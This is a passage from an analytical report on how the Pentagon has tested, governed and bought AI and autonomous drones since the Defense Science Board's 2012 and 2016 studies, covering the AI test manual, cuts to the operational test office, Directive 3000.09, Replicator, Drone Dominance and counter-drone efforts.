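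Those monthly demonstrations resemble what the panel hoped to get from an executive committee, which was regular attention from people who could remove obstacles. But the panel also wanted the committee to oversee trust, and the strategy treated trust differently. GAO noted that Hegseth's memo specified that Responsible AI means using models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The earlier principles covered how the Pentagon and its machines should behave, while this addition concerned what suppliers could forbid. Within weeks, it was the central issue in the dispute with Anthropic.

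The strategy also leaves little time to check models. According to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for the Naval Postgraduate School's acquisition program, the strategy sets a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement, meant to keep the department's models level with the newest commercial ones. Thirty days may be enough to check whether a model refuses legitimate orders or leaks data, but it is little time to learn how a staff's judgment changes after months of relying on the model.

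### Testing software that learns

Testing was a problem long before the 30-day target. In 2012 the Defense Science Board explained that unmanned systems had reached the field without finishing their operational tests because urgent combat needs had forced prototypes out early. The systems were also hard to test. Pentagon testers were used to checking every path through a program against every requirement, but nobody can list all the situations an autonomous machine might meet as its surroundings change. The task force wanted research on choosing test cases, building realistic simulations and measuring how much users trust a system.

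In 2015 a Pentagon working group produced a research roadmap along these lines. Its goals included building evidence across successive stages of testing and using software to monitor a machine's behavior while it runs.

The 2016 panel concentrated on software that learns, and called the Pentagon's methods for testing it inadequate. A supply program that learns from each shipment may plan the same delivery differently in March than in January, and both plans may be good, so testers have no single correct answer to check against. The panel suggested trying new methods on logistics, where experts can quickly judge whether a plan would work. More generally, testers would simulate thousands of random but realistic situations, measure how often the system did well, and then run live tests of the most extreme ones to check whether the simulation was reliable.

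The panel called for testing throughout a system's service life, which conflicted with the Pentagon's strict separation of developmental and operational testing. Engineers use developmental testing to find faults as they build, while operational testing checks whether troops can use the result under realistic conditions. The panel asked the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who independently assesses whether weapons work, to develop a new approach with the developmental testers.

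That office issued its rules for AI more than eight years later, in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). The manual follows much of the panel's advice. Testing has to keep pace with changes to the software and continue while troops are using it. Testers must keep an independent set of data that developers never see and that includes conditions unlike those in the training data. The Air Force's overconfident missile-recognition software would probably have done badly on such a test. Testers also have to record any new behavior a system develops as it learns.

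However, the manual applies mainly to supervised learning, in which software learns from labeled examples, as Maven's image recognition did. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The office planned to add both when suitable test procedures had matured. As a result, when the Pentagon ordered the wide use of generative models, its main operational testing manual for AI didn't cover them. Officials do test new models before deployment, as Judge Lin found in the Anthropic case, but that is different from testing how well a command staff fights with them.

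In February 2025, the Department of Defense issued a guidebook for developmental testers of AI, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A guidebook for autonomous systems followed that September. The general rules for testing weapons have changed less. GAO made 13 recommendations for revising them, including requirements for iterative testing and continuing input from users, both of which the panel wanted in 2016. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the Pentagon was still planning the revisions that would involve testers in decisions about how to buy a weapon.

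### Directive 3000.09

In November 2012, the Pentagon issued a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, for weapons that choose their own targets. The directive allows these weapons but requires thorough testing and "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must also review some of them before development and again before fielding. The rules are lighter for weapons whose operators select the targets.

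A January 2023 revision clarified which weapons need the senior review. One official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to a news article by the Department of Defense (now the Department of War).

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requiring a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed schedule for revision. Yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. Critics were more worried about the purpose, which was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quoted it.

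Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment over the use of force. Senators Coons and Reed (2026) proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law, where a defense secretary could not change them alone.

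### Cutting the testers

On May 27, 2025, less than six months after the operational test office issued its AI manual, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected the reorganization to save more than $300 million a year.

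GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the office's authorized civilian positions before and after the order:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

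Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126. By either count, the cut was deep and only partly reversed. Cyber testing regained most of its positions, but land warfare regained almost none. The office also lost the directorate that covered emerging technologies.

The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, so the cuts cannot explain the whole decline. But the office was watching only 15 of about 110 programs on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, a fast track for buying weapons, and its staff feared that the services could use it to avoid legally required tests.

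GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they didn't know. Those employees told the auditors that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The auditors did not identify a case of this happening. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, had called the cuts "reckless and damaging" when Hegseth announced them.

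Hegseth defended such risks in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He also made speed of delivery the Pentagon's "organizing principle". He has a point, since troops can also die waiting for a weapon that is still in testing. But skipping a test leaves any faults in place, and if the software is brittle, soldiers may discover this only when they use it.

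The Defense Science Board's 2016 panel also wanted speed, and wrote that the time from concept to first fielding should be the main measure of performance. It expected the Pentagon to make faster fielding safe by testing systems earlier and continuing to test them after they reached the troops. That kind of testing takes more work over a system's life, but the Pentagon cut the independent staff who would have overseen it.

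### Did adoption wait for trust?

The panel forecast that, except in extreme cases, the Pentagon would not adopt autonomous systems that people did not trust. Responsible AI rests on a similar theory, and GAO says the 2022 plan was meant to speed up adoption by building trust to overcome hesitation. By 2026 adoption had sped up a great deal, while most of the Responsible AI jobs were empty and the independent test office was half its former size.

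The people using the software may still have trusted it. Soldiers who had practiced with Maven for years had reason to rely on it, and a commander may learn more from exercises than from a test report. If the panel meant only that people use what they trust, Maven fits the forecast well.

But the panel also wanted the decision to deploy to rest on trust, which requires more than willing users. Hegseth's strategy instead set department-wide deadlines, including for generative models that the operational testers did not yet have procedures to evaluate. Competition with other countries and pressure from senior leaders motivated the deadlines.

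The forecast was wrong even allowing for its exception for extreme cases. That exception might cover the unfinished drones sent to Iraq and Afghanistan, and perhaps Maven's growth during the war with Iran. But the January 2026 strategy came before that war and also covered routine office work, which people had long done without AI. If rivalry with China makes every use of AI an extreme case, nothing could prove the forecast wrong.

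The panel probably overestimated how much users must trust software before they adopt it, when the software only gives advice. A staff officer can try a language model on a supply report, check the result and discard it if necessary, so the Pentagon can distribute such tools widely before anyone knows how reliable they are. This becomes dangerous if officers later stop checking the results.

People have no such chance to check a weapon that picks its own target, and the evidence on these weapons fits the forecast better. After the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, Breaking Defense examined a statement suggesting that the Pentagon had not yet required any weapon to undergo the senior review. Perhaps no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need one, which would support the panel's view that the Pentagon would hold back. But the deputy secretary can waive most of the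 review "in cases of urgent military need", and DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) said the department had disclosed little about how it applies the directive. If officials had been granting waivers, they would have been acting on urgent need rather than trust in the weapons, as in the earlier case.

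## Replicator: buying cheap autonomous drones in large numbers

In August 2023 the Pentagon promised that its Replicator program would field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. It appears to have delivered only hundreds by the deadline. The Board's 2016 panel had urged the Pentagon to explore this kind of force, made up of machines simple enough to build in bulk and cheap enough to lose. Both the 2012 and 2016 panels had warned that enemies would build such a force.

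### Small-unit aircraft and swarm games

In 2016 drones rarely helped small infantry units in a fight. Two soldiers had to drop other tasks to launch a Raven, a small reconnaissance drone, and larger aircraft often took too long to arrive. The Defense Science Board's panel proposed keeping 10 to 40 medium-sized aircraft overhead to serve many units at once. A squad would request support through a phone app or an earpiece, and the aircraft would divide the work among themselves. The aircraft could keep working without a radio link unless the task involved lethal force.

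The panel wanted the Marine Corps and its research partners to try this in a training exercise with ten or more aircraft and a harmless stand-in for the weapons. The work would cost $40 million over three years.

It also proposed annual "swarm games", which the Army would run for about $25 million a year. One team would try to carry out a mission with a massive swarm while another tried to stop it, possibly under different rules, and the organizers would jam everyone's radios. The government would offer basic machines so entrants could focus on software and tactics.

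The panel thought most of the Pentagon's swarm research was aimed at the wrong kind of swarm. Those projects tended to combine different types of vehicles, give each one complex reasoning and have them exchange detailed updates. Advocates of swarms liked to cite insects, but insects do almost the opposite. Fire ants follow a few simple rules with little direct communication, yet they link their bodies into a raft that carries the colony across water. Hundreds or thousands of identical machines built on that principle would be cheap, and jamming would not cripple them because they would hardly need to communicate.

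Simple machines can behave in complicated ways as a group. Natural selection has had millions of years to eliminate harmful rules from ant colonies, but a drone swarm's rules are new. The panel admitted that it would be difficult to predict whether a swarm's response to new conditions would help or harm the mission.

The panel did not entirely follow its own advice. Its small-unit aircraft were a mixed team with complicated coordination, because a squad may need a camera, a radio relay and a jammer at the same time. The panel also wanted a competition to design an aircraft with interchangeable payloads, which would have made the team somewhat more uniform.

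### The budgets

The panel's cost estimates for its ten demonstration projects add up to between $1.15 billion and $1.21 billion. About half of that, $580 million, was for managing radio frequencies. The co-chairs had decided against recommending major new programs because budgets were tight.

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Small-unit aircraft trial (2016 proposal) | $40 million | Three years |
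| Swarm games (2016 proposal) | $25 million | Each year |
| All ten demonstration projects (2016 proposal) | $1.15–1.21 billion | Two to five years |
| Replicator's first phase | About $1 billion | Two years |
| Army purchase of small drones | $1 billion | Two years |
| Drone Dominance request, fiscal 2027 | $53.6 billion | One year |
| Hegseth's separate request | About $50 billion | One time |

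The 2027 request is about 45 times the cost of all ten projects. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that it includes $14.4 billion for defending against unmanned systems and $13.5 billion for supplying forces under threat. The $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy" is the part closest to the panel's interests, and it alone is nearly four times the cost of the ten projects.

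Buying a fleet always costs more than demonstrating one, so the gap does not show that the panel misjudged its projects. But an exercise with ten aircraft could not have shown whether American companies could build thousands, and building drones in those numbers became one of Replicator's main problems.

### What Replicator delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. The goal was to field "multiple thousands" of machines in several domains, such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. They would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that the Pentagon could accept losing many of them. Hicks wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

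Hicks ran Replicator through something close to the executive committee that the Board had recommended. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history of the program by Hicks and Sherman, describes a steering group that met quarterly under Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Army, Navy and Air Force bought the drones. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the Pentagon work with commercial technology companies, coordinated the effort.

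The committee moved quickly at first. The Pentagon can take one to two years to confirm a military need and choose a system to meet it, but Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her announcement. Officials settled the question together on a secure call instead of passing a memo from office to office as they normally would.

The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists some of the systems the Pentagon chose, including two Anduril drones, a small aircraft from Performance Drone Works and AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a flying munition that can circle before it strikes. Deliveries began in spring 2024.

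T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase, said in August 2025 that DIU had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left a few months earlier, and that the program was on track at that point (Maher 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). The trade publication MeriTalk reported that thousands more were on contract. Several current and former officials also put the number delivered in the hundreds, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

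The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025), and some of these accounts may come from the same few people. Allen's figure also leaves out the last months before the deadline. But he had a strong incentive to give the highest number he could, so the total was probably in the hundreds.

The Pentagon has released few details about how autonomous the machines were. A soldier using a Switchblade 600 picks the target on a screen and can call off the strike. Under the 2016 panel's definition, a drone that flies itself to a target a person has chosen is closer to automated than autonomous.

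Hicks approved a second group of purchases in summer 2024, emphasizing software that would let different kinds of machines work together. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2026 that swarming would probably still require advances in AI or communications. Replicator therefore bought its first drones before it had the software to make them operate as a swarm. It was also trying to coordinate a mixed fleet, which the panel had called harder to build.

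### Why it fell short

Hicks and Sherman put much of the blame on Congress. Replicator was supposed to cost about $500 million a year, with most of the money already in the budget or moved from other programs. But Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late, and it funded the Pentagon for all of 2025 with a stopgap instead of a regular budget. A stopgap largely limits spending to the previous year's amounts and purposes.

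This surely slowed the program, but the risk was foreseeable. By Hicks and Sherman's own count, the Pentagon had spent nearly five years in total under such stopgaps since 2011. The analyst Bill Greenwalt was largely right when he told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances.

Industry was another constraint. The Chinese company DJI dominated the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, and American companies had little experience of making cheap military drones in bulk. Hicks had also announced the number and the deadline before choosing any systems, so nobody yet knew which factories would have to meet the goal. She did this deliberately, to stop the bureaucracy from weakening it.

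The Wall Street Journal, citing people who knew the program, reported in September 2025 that the military had also had trouble deciding how troops should use some of the machines. The 2012 task force had found the same problem in Iraq and Afghanistan. Replicator aimed to deliver systems faster, and the military seems to have left some of the preparation for using them until after delivery.

Distrust of the machines is not prominent among these causes. Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead a war with China, had asked for such drones before Replicator began, and other commands offered lists of systems they had already tried. Hicks and Sherman do describe years of resistance inside the services. They recall that Defense Secretary Robert Gates struggled to persuade Air Force leaders that Predators belonged in the service's future, and that the Navy turned a planned carrier-based strike drone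 into a refueling tanker. But money and tradition drove that resistance as much as doubts about whether the machines worked.

### Was it a success anyway?

Hicks and Sherman, who defend the program, write that "Replicator was never just about buying drones." They also wanted to show that the Pentagon could take a promising prototype into mass production, and then to repeat the process with other technologies. By November 2024 the program had made awards to more than 30 companies, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry.

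Hegseth, who worked for the next administration and had no need to flatter Hicks's program, testified in June 2025 that it had made "enormous strides". Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favors military restraint, responded to such claims by pointing out that the program's drones numbered in the hundreds. It added that technical problems persisted and the costs remained unclear.

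The defense has some support in the steering group's charter, which officials wrote before the launch and which listed removing obstacles to faster buying among the group's purposes. But Hicks chose a public target that anyone could check, and the program appears to have missed it by a wide margin. The faster process got the Pentagon to a decision sooner, but delays followed in funding, production and use.

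### From Replicator to Drone Dominance

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's work to a new organization, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, because officials worried that the program was going too slowly. When asked about Replicator that December, the head of Indo-Pacific Command said it was alive.

The larger effort is now Drone Dominance, which aims to buy far more drones at much lower prices. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. If Replicator had bought 3,000 machines with the same money, the average price would have been about $330,000, although that would have included boats and software.

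The Army expected to deliver tens of thousands of these drones in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. In October 2026 Hegseth told an Army conference that the Pentagon would deal with "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and eventually millions, though he may have meant the fiscal year, which had just begun. These figures are plans, and Replicator was also officially on track seven months before its deadline.

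Cheap, standard drones in these quantities are much closer to what the 2016 panel had in mind than Replicator's mixed fleet was, but they lack the autonomy the panel expected. It assumed that large numbers would force the Pentagon to let machines coordinate themselves, because people cannot steer a thousand drones at once. Soldiers generally fly small attack drones one at a time, though, as both sides do in Ukraine, and an army with enough pilots can use hundreds of thousands that way. The panel was right about the value of cheap machines in large numbers, but it seems to have overestimated how much autonomy they would need.

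Hegseth has also abandoned the committee model. In July 2026 he created a drone office that took authority from the services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). Its head, titled "direct reporting portfolio manager", covers both offensive and defensive systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he hopes to establish by October 2027 if Congress passes the necessary legislation. It would have "service-like authorities" and would both buy and use drones, according to Vincent (2026) in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing for it. Hegseth also announced new military specialties in autonomy, much like the career tracks the Board had wanted.

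A command that operates its own drones avoids only part of the handover problem that the Board associated with central offices. Ordinary combat units are also supposed to get drones, and they will need training, spare parts and replacements long after the first delivery.

### Who owns the software

The 2012 task force complained that most drones at the time ran on software that belonged to the manufacturer, so the Pentagon had to go back to the same company for every improvement. The Defense Science Board advised the services to buy the autonomy software separately from the vehicle. The government would own the software and publish its interfaces, so any contractor or laboratory could add to it. If a service had to buy both together, the contract should at least give the government full ownership, including the source code.

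Replicator followed the advice to separate software from the machines it runs on. The Pentagon chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for commanding the machines. When Hicks told the sponsors of new systems in the second group to find their own money, she made an exception for this shared software. That made sense, because the sponsor of one drone has little reason to pay for software that serves everyone else's.

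It is unclear whether Replicator followed the advice about ownership. The Congressional Research Service describes the selection of the seven companies but does not say who owns their code. One of them, Anduril, also makes several of Replicator's machines, so the Pentagon could still end up depending on a single company for both the machines and the software.

The Pentagon may also be unable to get full ownership of the software, and may not need it. Many of the newer companies developed their products with investors' money and would be reluctant to sell the source code. Published interfaces would still let the Pentagon replace one company's software with another's, which would address much of the 2012 report's complaint. But the Pentagon still couldn't inspect or repair code that a company refused to share. Its dispute with Anthropic shows how much that kind of dependence on a supplier can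 matter.

### The warnings about enemy drones

The 2012 task force expected enemies to use drones too. More than 50 countries had bought unmanned surveillance aircraft, and university students were building intelligent robots as coursework. The task force predicted harassment on the battlefield, surveillance before an attack, and attacks on the United States. It said small drones launched covertly from the ground would be especially hard to counter, even where American aircraft controlled the sky. It found "little evidence of planning" for these threats and warned that enemy drones could become the next "knowable" surprise.

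In 2016 the second panel called for immediate action. To show how easily anyone could get the technology, it cited a $400 drone on Alibaba that could fly itself and carry a kilogram. The panel complained that the Pentagon's work on the threat was fragmented and often too secret to share. It wanted a permanent team to play the enemy, and exercises in which opposing forces used autonomous machines.

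Later attacks have borne out the warnings. In January 2024 an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers with an attack drone at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. That drone was probably larger than the ones that most worried the 2012 task force. The attack closest to the task force's description came on June 1, 2025, when Ukraine struck air bases deep inside Russia with more than 100 small drones that its agents had smuggled into the country. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed half of those, still a heavy loss from an attack with cheap drones.

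In 2019 the Pentagon put the Army in charge of developing defenses against small drones, but Hicks and Sherman write that by 2024 several separate efforts still needed to be coordinated. That September Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin made counter-drone defense the subject of Replicator's second phase. Drones reminded him of the roadside bombs that had killed many of his troops in Iraq, and unidentified drones had been flying over bases in the United States.

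In August 2025, nine years after the panel complained of fragmentation, Hegseth put a new organization, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, in charge and gave it the second phase's resources. The task force announced that phase's first purchase in January 2026.

Nobody can say whether earlier preparation would have saved the soldiers at Tower 22. But much of what the Board recommended was inexpensive: threat assessments, war games and teams that studied American forces as an enemy would. The Pentagon would have had to buy defensive equipment eventually, and war games might have shown commanders sooner how much they needed.
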